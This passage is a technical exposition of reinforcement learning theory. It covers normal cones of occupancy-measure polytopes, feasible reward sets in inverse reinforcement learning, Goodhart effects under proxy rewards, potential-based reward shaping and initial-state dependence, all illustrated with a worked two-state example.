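For such an expert the reward determines v and u, so the rays are linearly independent of one another and of the lineality space. The lineality space has dimension n and there are n(m−1) rays, so the rays and a basis of the lineality space together form a basis of the nm-dimensional reward space. Every reward, feasible or not, is therefore uniquely determined by its n values v(s) and n(m−1) slacks u(s,a), and it lies in the cone exactly when no slack is negative.

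For the policy ba, the rays are (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, −1). The reward (0, 0, 1, 0) equals Mᵀ(1, 2) plus half the first ray and 1.5 times the second.

The cones of all such experts look alike in these coordinates, but they differ in width because the angles between their rays, after projecting out the lineality space, depend on the transition probabilities and γ.

### Unique optima and ties

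If r is in the interior of N(d_E), the expert's occupancy measure is the only optimal one. Wu and colleagues prove this by changing one entry of the reward at a time, but a single change is enough. Suppose another occupancy measure d′ were also optimal under r. For any ε > 0, adding ε(d′ − d_E) to r would put d′ ahead of d_E by ε|d′ − d_E|². The new reward would be outside the cone however small ε is, so r could not be in the interior.

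Policies tie when the reward is on the boundary of a vertex's cone. If the expert visits every state, some slack u(s,a) is zero for such a reward, and the policy that takes a in s and otherwise copies the expert has the same return as the expert.

Wu and colleagues define the margin of a reward as the largest c such that any change whose entries have absolute values summing to at most c keeps the reward in the cone. For ba and the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), the margin is 1/2. The shortest way out of the cone is to raise r(1a). When r(1a) reaches 1/2, staying in state 1 forever is worth 1, the same as moving to state 2.

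Their application is reward design, in which a leader adds rewards to an environment to steer a follower. In one test, the leader defends a computer network and places decoys for an attacker. Two ways of valuing the decoys, (1.218, 0) and (2.667, 1.333), both gave the defender a payoff of 0.655 if the attacker broke ties in the defender's favour. When the attacker broke ties against the defender, the first gave only 0.248, while the second still gave 0.655. The second had a margin of 1.333 within the set of rewards the defender could create. An observer who picks a feasible reward on the boundary runs the same risk, since an agent trained on it may match the expert's return without behaving like the expert.

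### The normal fan

The normal cones of all the faces of a polytope make up its normal fan. Wu and colleagues divide reward space in this way and call the cones reward regions. The cones of the vertices cover the whole space, because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. They overlap only on their boundaries, because a reward in the interior of one cone has a single optimum, so it is in no other vertex's cone.

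The cones of two vertices intersect in the cone of the smallest face that contains both. For the neighbouring vertices aa and ba, that face is the side between them, and its cone is three-dimensional. For the opposite vertices aa and bb, it is the whole kite, so their cones share only the two-dimensional lineality space.

If every policy visits every state, each vertex cone has one wall for each of its n(m−1) advantage inequalities. At a typical point on a wall, only one slack u(s,a) is zero, and the optimal policies are the expert, the policy that switches to a in s, and their mixtures. Just beyond the wall, the switched policy is the unique optimum. Crossing a wall therefore generically changes the optimal action in one state, which corresponds to moving between adjacent vertices of D.

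For example, let the reward move in a straight line from (1, 0, 1.1, 0), which favours staying, to (0, 1, 0.1, 1), which favours switching. The optimal policy is aa for the first 45% of the way, ba until 55%, and then bb. If we subtract 0.1 from r(2a) along the whole line, the reward passes through the constant vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) at the midpoint, where all four cones meet and both actions change at once. A small change to almost any such line makes the two actions change at different points.

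*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* gives a related result for processes with several reward functions, where each policy has a vector of returns and these vectors also form a polytope. If the process can start in any state, then for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at neighbouring vertices differ in their action in only one state. The paper's algorithm solves one ordinary planning problem and then moves from policy to policy, testing only those that differ from the current one in a single state. Weighting the reward functions selects a point in a low-dimensional slice of reward space, and changing the weights moves that point across walls of the fan.

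The slice of state-only rewards in the two-state example is an exception to "almost all", because both walls of ba's cone meet the slice in the same line, R(1) = R(2). Moving a state-only reward across this line changes the optimal policy directly from ba to ab.

### Shares of reward space

All vertex cones have full dimension, but they occupy unequal shares of reward space. We can compare these shares by drawing rewards isotropically, so that all directions are equally likely, for instance by drawing each entry independently from a standard normal distribution. The reward's component in the lineality space doesn't affect which policy is optimal. Removing it leaves a vector in the n(m−1)-dimensional space of directions along D, and the direction of this vector is also uniformly distributed.

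In the example, this leaves a plane divided into four sectors. Each sector's edges are perpendicular to the two sides of the kite that meet at the corresponding corner, so its angle is 180° minus the kite's angle there. At aa, the sides point along

4(ba − aa) = (−2, 1, 1, 0) and 4(ab − aa) = (1, 0, −2, 1),

where the policy names stand for their occupancy measures. The dot product is −4 and both lengths are √6, so the cosine of the angle is −2/3. The kite's angle is 131.8°, the sector's is 48.2°, and aa is optimal for 48.2/360 = 13.4% of rewards. The other corners work the same way.

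| Policy | Cosine of the kite's angle | Kite's angle | Cone's angle | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | −2/3 | 131.8° | 48.2° | 13.4% |
| ab | 1/√21 | 77.4° | 102.6° | 28.5% |
| ba | 1/√21 | 77.4° | 102.6° | 28.5% |
| bb | 2/7 | 73.4° | 106.6° | 29.6% |

The angles must be computed from the four-dimensional vectors. In the plot of the two switching frequencies, the corner at aa is a right angle, which would incorrectly give aa a share of 25%.

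The policy aa has the smallest share because its two conditions conflict. It is optimal if

2r(1a) ≥ r(1b) + r(2a) and 2r(2a) ≥ r(2b) + r(1a).

A high reward for staying in state 1 helps satisfy the first condition, but it also makes leaving state 2 more attractive, which makes the second harder to satisfy. The conditions for bb are 3r(1a) ≤ 2r(1b) + r(2b) and 3r(2a) ≤ r(1b) + 2r(2b), so a high reward for either switch helps satisfy both.

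The shares also depend on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the share of aa falls to 2.4%, while bb has 30.4% and ab and ba have 33.6% each. When future rewards carry more weight, it is rarely optimal to stay in whichever state the process starts in.

The polytope has mⁿ vertices, so the average share is 1/mⁿ, or about 2 × 10⁻²² in the gridworld. Knowing that a particular deterministic policy is optimal therefore rules out nearly all rewards, even though the remaining set still has all 144 dimensions.

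These shares depend on the isotropic draw. If the observer considers only state-only rewards and draws R(1) and R(2) isotropically, ab and ba each get half, while aa and bb get a share of zero because they are optimal only when R(1) = R(2). Wu and colleagues give a gridworld in which a policy also has zero share. The leader can add reward in two cells, and one deterministic policy takes an action after which chance decides which of the two the follower reaches. That policy is optimal only if both routes are equally rewarding, so it occupies only a line in the leader's two-dimensional slice of reward space.

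### Abrupt changes under a proxy reward

A proxy reward stands in for the true objective during training. The optimal vertex stays the same throughout a cone and changes at its walls, so a small change in the proxy can have a large effect on the true return.

In the example, suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the proxy is the reward (0, x, 1, 0) from the previous section, so x is the proxy's error. As x rises from 0 to 3, ba remains optimal for the proxy and has the best possible true return, 3/4. At x = 3 the proxy reaches the wall between the normal cones of ba and bb, and beyond it a policy trained on the proxy has a true return of 0.

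Karwowski and colleagues studied Goodhart's law during training, before the policy reaches the optimum. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this means that as training increases the proxy return, the true return first rises and then falls.

They explain the reversal with steepest ascent, which always moves through D in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior of D, this direction is the proxy's component along D. If it makes an angle of less than 90° with the true reward's component, the true return rises as well. Eventually the path reaches the boundary and continues along it, in the direction of the proxy's projection onto that part of the boundary. The true return can fall along this new direction, but only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle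 between the proxy and the normal of the boundary.

The two-state example can reproduce this. The path starts at the uniformly random policy, whose true return is 1/4. With x = 4, it first moves in the direction (−1.8, 1.1, 0.3, 0.4). The third entry is positive, so the true return rises, reaching 7/24 when d(1a) hits zero. The path then follows the side of the kite to bb, and the true return drops to 0. With x = 2, the path reaches the midpoint of the same side, where the true return is 3/8, but then turns the other way and ends at ba.

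Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar jump in a process with two states and two actions, where the trained policy moves to a different corner once the angle between the true reward and the proxy passes a threshold. At full optimisation, this threshold is where the proxy crosses a wall of the fan, though they don't explain it using normal cones.

To estimate how common such drops are, they sampled gridworlds, a cliff-walking task, random processes with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped processes. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, set a random fraction of the entries to zero, and took the first function as the true reward. They made ten proxies by interpolating between the two. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure, using either an entropy bonus that shrinks as the pressure grows or a policy that increasingly favours high-value actions.

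The true return rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This frequency depends on the chosen mix of environments and on the use of random proxies, so it is not an estimate for proxies that people design or learn from data. Further tests weakly support the geometric account. The drop tended to be larger for proxies at a greater angle from the true reward, with a correlation of 0.29, while the number of states made no significant difference.

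The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the angle between the proxy and true rewards is known to be at most θ. Moving from one occupancy measure to another cannot lower the true return if the gain in proxy return, divided by the distance moved, is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's component along D. Stopping at the first step that fails this test prevented the drop in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because the test has to cover every reward within the angle, not just the true one.

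## Why does flow conservation yield potential-based shaping?

People who train reinforcement learning agents often add a bonus to the reward to speed up learning, such as a small payment for each step towards a distant goal. A badly chosen bonus changes the task, because the agent may learn to collect the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), avoids this. The designer picks any function φ on the states, the potential, and pays the bonus

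F(s,a,s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for each transition from s to s′. The optimal policies stay the same whatever φ is. Averaging these bonuses over the next state gives exactly the rewards Mᵀv, the part of the slack form that a feasible reward can gain or lose freely.

### From flow conservation to the potential

As in the comparison of the two linear programs for planning, flow conservation gives

(Mᵀv)·d = v·(Md) = (1−γ)μ0·v.

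The right side does not depend on d, so adding Mᵀv to a reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Geometrically, the flow-conservation constraint for state s fixes the dot product of d with the corresponding row of M at (1−γ)μ0(s) for every d in D. So the rows of M are normal to the affine hull of D, the smallest flat space that contains D. The vector Mᵀv is a sum of these rows with weights v(s), and all such sums form the shaping subspace U. In the two-state example, U is the two-dimensional set of directions perpendicular to the plane of the kite.

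The entry of Mᵀv at the pair (s,a) is v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a]. With v = −φ, this becomes

γE[φ(s′)|s,a] − φ(s),

which is the bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell averaged over the next state. Constant bonuses are a special case. If v equals c/(1−γ) in every state, each entry of Mᵀv is c.

In the example, take v = (2, 0), or equivalently φ = (−2, 0). The shaping reward is twice the first row of M, which is (1, 2, 0, −1). Its returns for the four deterministic policies are

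- aa: 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2
- ab: 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · (−1) = 1/2
- ba: 1/4 · 2 + 3/4 · 0 = 1/2
- bb: 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · (−1) = 1/2.

The formula predicts the same number, since (1−γ)μ0·v = 1/2 · (1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 0) = 1/2. (A different μ0 would give a different shift, but still the same one for every policy.)

An earlier section showed that adding a reward of x for the switch from state 1 to state 2, on top of the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), makes bb optimal once x exceeds 3. A shaping bonus can give more than 3 for that switch without changing the optimal policy. With v = (4, 0) the bonus is (2, 4, 0, −2), so the agent gets 4 for the switch, loses 2 when it goes back, and gets 2 for each step it stays in state 1. The returns of all four policies rise by 1, so ba remains the only optimal policy.

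### The telescoping sum

The usual proof follows a single trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2, … instead of using visit frequencies. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) write it out in *Calculus on MDPs*. Over the first T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ_{t<T} γ^t (γφ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s_0),

because every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves. As T grows, γ^T φ(s_T) goes to zero. What remains is −φ(s_0), which no action can influence. Averaging over the starting state and multiplying by 1−γ gives −(1−γ)μ0·φ, the same shift as before.

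In the example with φ = (−2, 0), every trajectory from state 1 must therefore have a discounted return of 2. An agent that stays in state 1 collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. One that switches immediately and then stays in state 2 collects 2 + 0 + 0 + … = 2, and one that switches at every step collects 2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/8 + 1/8 − … = 2. Every trajectory from state 2 has a return of 0.

The two proofs cancel the same terms but group them differently. In the telescoping sum, each arrival cancels against the departure that follows it on the same trajectory. Flow conservation groups the terms by state. The total weight on φ(s) is the discounted transitions into s minus the departures from s, which equals −(1−γ)μ0(s) for every policy.

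Grouping by trajectory gives a result that holds on each trajectory, not only on average, and doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. It also covers potentials that change over time. If the bonus at time t is γφ(s′, t+1) − φ(s, t), the sum still telescopes as long as φ stays bounded. Jenner and colleagues credit this generalisation to Devlin and Kudenko. It matters in practice because, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while many systems revise their bonuses during training. The argument from flow conservation covers such bonuses only if time is made part of the state, because an occupancy measure adds up visits over time and doesn't record when they happen.

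Grouping by state identifies the shaping rewards as the normals of a known set, so we can use linear algebra to determine whether any other rewards have the same property.

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the work done by a conservative force depends only on the end points of a path. Jenner and colleagues make the analogy exact by treating γφ(s′) − φ(s) as a discounted gradient of φ. They define the divergence at each state as the outflow minus γ times the inflow. When all weights are equal, this divergence is the negative transpose of the gradient. The divergence of the transition frequencies is Md, so flow conservation means that this divergence at each state equals (1−γ) times the probability of starting there.

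### The converse for known dynamics

Suppose P is known, every state is reachable, and adding some f(s,a) to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. Then f = Mᵀv for some v. This follows from the dimension count in the previous section, since f must be perpendicular to every direction along D. Another proof constructs v.

Let π be the uniformly random policy and let v be its value function when f is the reward. Define g = f − Mᵀv, so that

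g(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)|s,a] − v(s).

This is the advantage of a in s over following π. Both f and Mᵀv give all policies equal returns, so g does too. That common return is zero, because the advantages of π's own actions average to zero in every state.

Now let π′ take action a in state s and follow π everywhere else. In all states except s, its advantages still average to zero, so its return under g is x(s)g(s,a), where x(s) is the frequency with which π′ visits s. This product must be zero. The frequency x(s) is positive because the random policy reaches every state and π′ behaves identically until it first reaches s, so g(s,a) = 0. The same argument works for every state and action, so f = Mᵀv.

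The proof also gives a test of whether two rewards differ by shaping. We subtract one from the other, solve n linear equations for the random policy's values under the difference, and check whether all nm advantages are zero. For the difference (1, 2, 0, −1), the equations give v = (2, 0), and all the advantages are zero.

The assumption that every state is reachable is necessary because a bonus for one action in an unreachable state does not change any policy's return, yet it need not have the form Mᵀv. The next section covers this case.

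### Rewards that depend on the next state

The bonus F depends on the next state, while the rewards r(s,a) do not. If we allow rewards R(s,a,s′), the converse must also allow changes that preserve the expected reward of each pair (s,a). These changes can move reward between the pair's possible next states and alter rewards for impossible transitions arbitrarily, without changing any return. Skalse and Abate (2024) call them S′-redistribution in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

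Two rewards R and R′ give every policy the same return exactly when they differ only by redistribution and by shaping with a potential whose average over the starting states is zero. If the returns may differ by the same constant for every policy, the potential's average can be anything.

Skalse and Abate prove this by counting dimensions. The occupancy measures span a space of dimension n(m−1) + 1, so the rewards that give every policy a return of zero form a space of dimension n²m − n(m−1) − 1. The redistributions and the allowed shaping terms all lie in this space, and together they span a subspace of the same dimension, nm(n−1) + n − 1, so they span all of it. Skalse and Abate get the dimension of the occupancy measures' span from a theorem in topology about continuous one-to-one maps, but the rank of M gives it directly.

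In the gridworld with 36 cells and four actions, a reward on transitions has 5,184 coordinates. Redistribution accounts for 5,040 dimensions and shaping for 36. The remaining 108 are the dimensions of D, and changing the reward along them changes how policies compare in return.

Shaping and redistribution overlap only in the zero reward. If a shaping term had zero expectation at every pair, then Mᵀφ would be zero, and φ would be zero too because M has full rank. Averaging R into r(s,a) therefore maps every redistribution to zero but loses no information about the potential. The remaining ambiguity is U, which has dimension n.

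### Known and unknown dynamics

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a converse of their own, which Jenner and colleagues describe and then generalise. It concerns a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities and wants a bonus that never affects the optimal policies. The claims are:

- Sufficiency (1999): for every potential φ, adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) preserves the set of optimal policies for all transition probabilities, all initial-state distributions and all original rewards.
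- Necessity (1999): if F(s,a,s′) does not have this form for any φ, then there are transition probabilities and an original reward for which adding F changes the set of optimal policies.
- Known dynamics: for a given P with every state reachable, if adding f(s,a) shifts the returns of all policies equally, then f = Mᵀv for some v.

The necessity theorem is about optimal policies and the result for known dynamics is about all returns, but their conditions are equivalent when F must be harmless for every original reward. Jenner and colleagues show that, for given dynamics, F meets this requirement exactly when every policy is optimal under F alone. If the original reward is zero, all policies are optimal, so they must all remain optimal once we add F, which means that F gives them equal returns. Conversely, if F gives all policies equal returns, adding it can't change any ranking. So for a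 known P, a bonus preserves the optimal policies for every original reward exactly when its average over the next state lies in U.

Whether a shaping function F is harmless can depend on the dynamics. In the two-state example, let F equal 5 when action a takes the agent from state 1 to state 2, and 0 otherwise. Action a never does this, so the average of F is zero, and F is harmless. But F is not potential-based, since it has different values for actions a and b on the same move from 1 to 2. If action a failed 10% of the time and sent the agent to state 2, F would add 0.5 to the expected reward for a in state 1, and an agent whose original reward was zero would no longer be indifferent. A designer can therefore use this F if they are sure of P, but otherwise has to rule out redistribution.

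With at least two actions and completely unknown dynamics, a short argument recovers the potential. Consider a process that starts in s, where two actions both lead to s′ with certainty. If all policies are optimal under F, then F must pay the same for both actions, so it depends only on the two states and we can write F(s,s′). Next, suppose that one action in s stays there, another leads to s′, and every action in s′ stays in s′. Staying in s forever must be worth as much as moving to s′ and staying there:

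F(s,s)/(1−γ) = F(s,s′) + γF(s′,s′)/(1−γ).

With φ(s) = −F(s,s)/(1−γ), this equation says that F(s,s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

This argument relies on the freedom to choose any dynamics, including ones that let an agent jump between any two states. Few designers know so little about the environment. In a gridworld, for example, the designer usually knows that the agent can only move between neighbouring cells, even if the position of the walls is uncertain. Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is still the only safe bonus when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that whenever a state might lead to two different next states, two different actions could lead to them. The 1999 conclusion can therefore hold when the designer knows something about the dynamics, but it does depend on the designer not knowing the probabilities of the remaining transitions.

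### When do two rewards agree?

Both converses require a bonus that works with every original reward. Inverse reinforcement learning usually compares two particular rewards under known dynamics, and the result depends on how much they must agree on. The table compares the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) from the two-state example with four others.

| Reward | aa | ab | ba | bb | What it shares with (0, 0, 1, 0) |
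|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | |
| (1, 2, 1, −1) | 1 | 1/2 | 5/4 | 1/2 | all returns, up to a constant |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3/2 | 0 | the ordering of all policies |
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 5/4 | 1 | the set of optimal policies |
| (0, 3, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | the optimality of ba |

The strictest condition, equal returns up to a constant, requires the difference between the rewards to lie in U. A later section shows that U is also the ambiguity that remains when the expert is entropy-regularised.

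We can compare rewards without this ambiguity by picking one representative from each set of rewards that differ only by shaping. Jenner and colleagues use the reward with zero divergence, which is also the shortest in the set. For rewards r(s,a) with equal weights, this representative is the projection of any reward in the set onto the directions along D. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1, −1) both project to (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4).

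Skalse and Abate show that the advantages of any fixed policy also work as a representative. If that policy is ba, both rewards have the representative (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2). This is the vector −u from the slack form, so for an expert like ba, the slack form splits a reward into a shaping term and its representative.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes the gaps between returns but not their order. Skalse and Abate prove that, once we average over next states, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when

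r′ = cr + Mᵀv

for some c > 0 and some v. To see why, start from a point inside D and move along D in a direction perpendicular to r. The return under r stays constant. If r′ ranks policies in the same way, the return under r′ must stay constant too. So the components of r and r′ along D are parallel, and they must point the same way because both returns increase together. If r gives every policy the same return, then so does r′, and both lie in U.

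The ordinary distance between two reward vectors is a poor measure of how much they disagree. The rewards r and 100r can be far apart but rank policies identically, while 0.001r and −0.001r are close but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore replace each reward by a representative, divide it by its length, and then measure the distance. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order policies identically. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the most return an agent can lose under one reward by switching to a policy that the other ranks at least as high. These bounds are relative to the range of possible returns and hold up to constants that depend on the environment.

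Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. For example, ba is the unique optimum under both (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0), but staying put (aa) is better than switching at every step (bb) under the first reward and worse under the second. Two rewards have the same set of optimal occupancy measures exactly when they lie in the relative interior of the same cone of the normal fan, meaning the cone's interior within its linear span. The reward (0, 3, 1, 0) is on the boundary of ba's cone, so its optimal set differs from that of the other two rewards.

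If the optimal policies visit every state, the slack form describes all rewards with the same optima. The new value function v′ can be any function, and the slack must be zero for optimal actions but can take any positive value for the others. Skalse and Abate prove this for policies that are optimal from every state. In the example, optimality from every state is the same as optimality from μ0 because the process can start in either state.

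The weakest condition is that one given policy is optimal under both rewards, which only requires them to lie in the same normal cone. Both positive scaling and replacing the reward by zero preserve this property. Sharing an optimal policy does not divide rewards into separate classes. For example, the zero reward shares an optimal policy with (0, 0, 1, 0), for which only ba is optimal, and with (0, 1, 0, 0), for which only bb is optimal, but those two rewards share no optimal policy.

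An observer who sees only that the expert follows ba, and assumes ba is optimal, learns only that the reward lies in the cone of ba. The observer still can't tell whether the expert would rather stay put or switch at every step if those were the only options.

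## What depends on the initial-state distribution?

The rewards that make an expert optimal from the initial-state distribution μ0 are r = Mᵀv − u, where v is any function on states and the slack u ≥ 0 is zero on the state-action pairs the expert visits. M depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on μ0. So μ0 affects the normal cone only by determining which pairs the expert visits. If the expert visits the same pairs under two initial distributions, the cone is the same, even though the polytopes and the returns differ.

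In the two-state example, let the process start in state 2 with probability p and in state 1 with probability 1−p. The deterministic policies then have the occupancy measures

- aa: (1−p, 0, p, 0)
- ab: (1−p/2, 0, 0, p/2)
- ba: (0, (1−p)/2, (1+p)/2, 0)
- bb: (0, (2−p)/3, 0, (1+p)/3).

Earlier sections used p = 1/2. For any other p strictly between 0 and 1, D is still a quadrilateral. Its corners move as p changes, but its angles stay the same because the four normal cones don't change. At p = 0 the corners aa and ab merge, and at p = 1 the corners aa and ba merge.

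### The return shift

The shaping subspace U is the row space of M, so it does not depend on μ0. A shaping reward Mᵀv changes every policy's return by (1−γ)μ0·v, which does depend on μ0. For v = (2, 0), the shaping reward is (1, 2, 0, −1), and it raises every return by 1−p. The increase is 1 if the process always starts in state 1 and 0 if it always starts in state 2.

Shaping leaves the returns themselves unchanged only if μ0·v = 0. The shaping rewards that meet this condition form an (n−1)-dimensional subspace of U, and a different μ0 gives a different subspace. At p = 1/2, the subspace consists of the multiples of (1, 3, −1, −3).

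The shift matters when we compare returns under different rewards, though not when we compare policies under a single reward. Reward-robust reinforcement learning compares returns across rewards, because the true reward is known only to lie in some set and the agent maximises its worst-case return over that set. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, shrink the set by using a single representative for rewards that differ only by shaping. This can change the worst case if it shifts returns.

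For example, suppose p = 1/2 and the true reward is either (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 0). The policy aa has a return of 1/2 under both, and no policy can guarantee more, because d(1a) and d(2a) sum to at most 1. Adding the shaping reward (1, 2, 0, −1) to the first candidate raises all its returns by 1/2, and the best guaranteed return becomes 2/3. The agent achieves this return by leaving state 1 with probability 1/2 and always staying in state 2. So the robust policy changes, although each candidate ranks the policies as before.

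Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a common start state with potential zero. The step out of that state earns a bonus of γφ(s_1), where s_1 is the first original state visited. This bonus cancels the shift from the later bonuses.

### Which projection removes all shaping?

The previous section compared rewards by projecting them onto the directions within the affine hull of D, which removes all of U. The linear span of D has one more dimension because the affine hull does not contain the origin. A reward perpendicular to the span gives every policy a return of zero, whereas a reward in U only has to give every policy the same return. Projecting onto the span therefore removes only the shaping rewards with μ0·v = 0 and leaves one dimension of shaping.

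Karwowski and colleagues define their projection as the one onto the linear span, which makes a policy's return exactly equal to the dot product of its occupancy measure with the projected reward. But they also state that the angle between two projected rewards is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that is true only for the projection onto the directions along D. Their proof refers to the smallest affine space that contains the polytope, rather than the linear span.

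The angle between two rewards can change greatly depending on whether they are projected onto the span or onto D. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1, −1) differ only by shaping, and their projections onto D are 0° apart, but at p = 1/2 their projections onto the span are about 30° apart. The rewards (10, 10, 11, 10) and (10, 10, 9, 10) rank all policies in opposite orders, and their projections onto D are 180° apart, but their projections onto the span are less than 5° apart.

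The early-stopping rule also needs the projection along D, because its threshold grows with the length of the projected proxy. If we used the span instead, adding a large enough constant to the proxy would stop training at the first step, even though a constant doesn't change which policy is better.

### Rewards in unreachable states

If no policy can reach a state from μ0, every occupancy measure is zero there, so the rewards in that state don't affect any policy's return. These rewards can take any value, which means the directions that change only them belong to the lineality space of every normal cone.

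No action in a reachable state leads to an unreachable one, so the reachable states form a smaller Markov decision process of their own. Let n_r be their number. Shaping within the smaller process contributes n_r dimensions to the lineality space, and each pair in an unreachable state contributes one, for a total of

n_r + (n − n_r)m.

This is n if every state is reachable, and each unreachable state adds m−1.

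Suppose we add a state 3 to the two-state process. In state 3, action a stays and action b leads to state 1, but the process never starts in state 3 and no other state leads to it. D is the same quadrilateral with two more coordinates that are always zero. The lineality space has 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions, while U has only three. A bonus for 3a alone is in the lineality space but not in U. To write it as Mᵀv, we would need v to be zero in states 1 and 2, since the bonus changes no rewards there. The entries for state 3 would then be v(3)/2 for a and v(3) for b, so a bonus for a would require one for b.

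This is why the converse in the previous section, that only shaping shifts all returns equally, requires every state to be reachable. It holds again if the process starts in state 3 with any positive probability.

### Experts who visit every state

If the expert visits every state, the visited state-action pairs are those whose action the expert takes with positive probability in that state. These pairs don't depend on the initial distribution μ0, so the cone is the same for every μ0 under which the expert visits every state.

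The policy ba visits both states for every p < 1. At p = 0, D is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3), of which the second is ba. Comparing ba with the other two corners and clearing fractions gives

2r(1a) ≤ r(1b) + r(2a) and 2r(2b) ≤ 3r(2a) − r(1b).

These are the same inequalities as at p = 1/2, but the expert's lead over other policies changes with p. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), ba leads aa by (1−p)/2, because the two policies behave differently only if the process starts in state 1.

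### Policies that share a vertex

At p = 0, the policies aa and ab both start in state 1 and stay there, so they have the same occupancy measure, (1, 0, 0, 0), although they would act differently in state 2. State 2 is reachable, since the agent could switch to it, but neither policy visits it.

A completion of the expert is any policy that acts like the expert in the states the expert visits and does anything in all other states. The expert is optimal from μ0 under r exactly when some completion is optimal from every state under r. The normal cone at such a vertex, d_E, is therefore the union, over all completions, of the sets of rewards that make the completion optimal from every state.

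If a completion of the expert's policy is optimal from every state, then the expert is optimal from μ0. Starting from μ0, the completion visits only states that the expert visits and acts as the expert does there, so both have the occupancy measure d_E.

For the other direction, suppose the expert is optimal from μ0 under r, and let v* be the optimal value function. The proof of the slack form showed that the slacks of v* are zero on every pair the expert visits, which means that

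v*(s) = r(s,a) + γE[v*(s′)|s,a]

for every visited state s and every action a the expert takes there. In each unvisited state, pick an action for which the same equation holds. Such an action exists because v* is the optimal value function. The resulting completion satisfies the equation in every state, so v* is its own value function, and it is optimal from every state.

The proof picks a single action in each unvisited state, so it is enough to consider completions that are deterministic in those states. If the expert leaves k states unvisited, the union consists of at most m^k cones. This union is convex because it is a normal cone, although a union of convex cones is usually not convex.

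In the example, the cones of the two completions when optimality must hold from every state are

- aa: 2r(1a) ≥ r(1b) + r(2a) and 2r(2a) ≥ r(1a) + r(2b)
- ab: 3r(1a) ≥ 2r(1b) + r(2b) and 2r(2a) ≤ r(1a) + r(2b).

The last inequality in each line determines whether it is better to stay in state 2 or to leave it. Together the two cones make up the set

2r(1a) ≥ r(1b) + r(2a) and 3r(1a) ≥ 2r(1b) + r(2b),

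because in each half the missing inequality follows from the other two. These are also the comparisons of the corner (1, 0, 0, 0) with ba and with bb.

The reward (1, 0, 0, 2) is in this set. For an agent that starts in state 1, staying there is optimal. From state 2, staying gives a reward of 0, while switching gives 2 immediately and 1 at every later step, for a value of 3. The policy aa is therefore optimal from state 1 but not from state 2, and ab is the completion that is optimal from both.

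For this reward, the slack form no longer fully determines v. The pair 1a has zero slack, so v(1) = 2, but v(2) can be anything from 3 to 4. The optimal value of state 2 is 3.

The next table gives the share of isotropically drawn rewards that make each policy optimal from μ0.

| Start | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either state | 13.4% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| always state 1 | 41.9% | 41.9% | 28.5% | 29.6% |
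| always state 2 | 41.9% | 28.5% | 41.9% | 29.6% |

When two policies share a vertex, each is listed with their combined share, so the last two rows add up to more than 100%. An observer who always sees ba start from state 2 learns less about its reward than one who sometimes sees it start from state 1.

The first row applies even if the probability of starting in one of the states is one in a million, so the cone changes abruptly when that probability reaches zero, although the returns do not. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 2), the return of aa is 3p/2 lower than that of ab, so when p = 0.001, aa is not optimal, but its return is only 0.0015 lower. A set that allows small suboptimality gaps, which a later section covers, changes more smoothly.

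### Optimal everywhere or only from the start?

Papers on inverse reinforcement learning use the term "feasible reward set" for two different sets. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines a Markov decision process without an initial distribution and calls a policy optimal if no action has a positive advantage in any state. Its explicit formula for the feasible rewards is the slack form, with u equal to zero on every action the expert takes in any state, including states the expert would not reach from a particular start. This set is also a normal cone, but of the polytope for a μ0 that is positive everywhere. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) also requires optimality in every state, but for finite-horizon processes, and restricts rewards to the range from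 −1 to 1.

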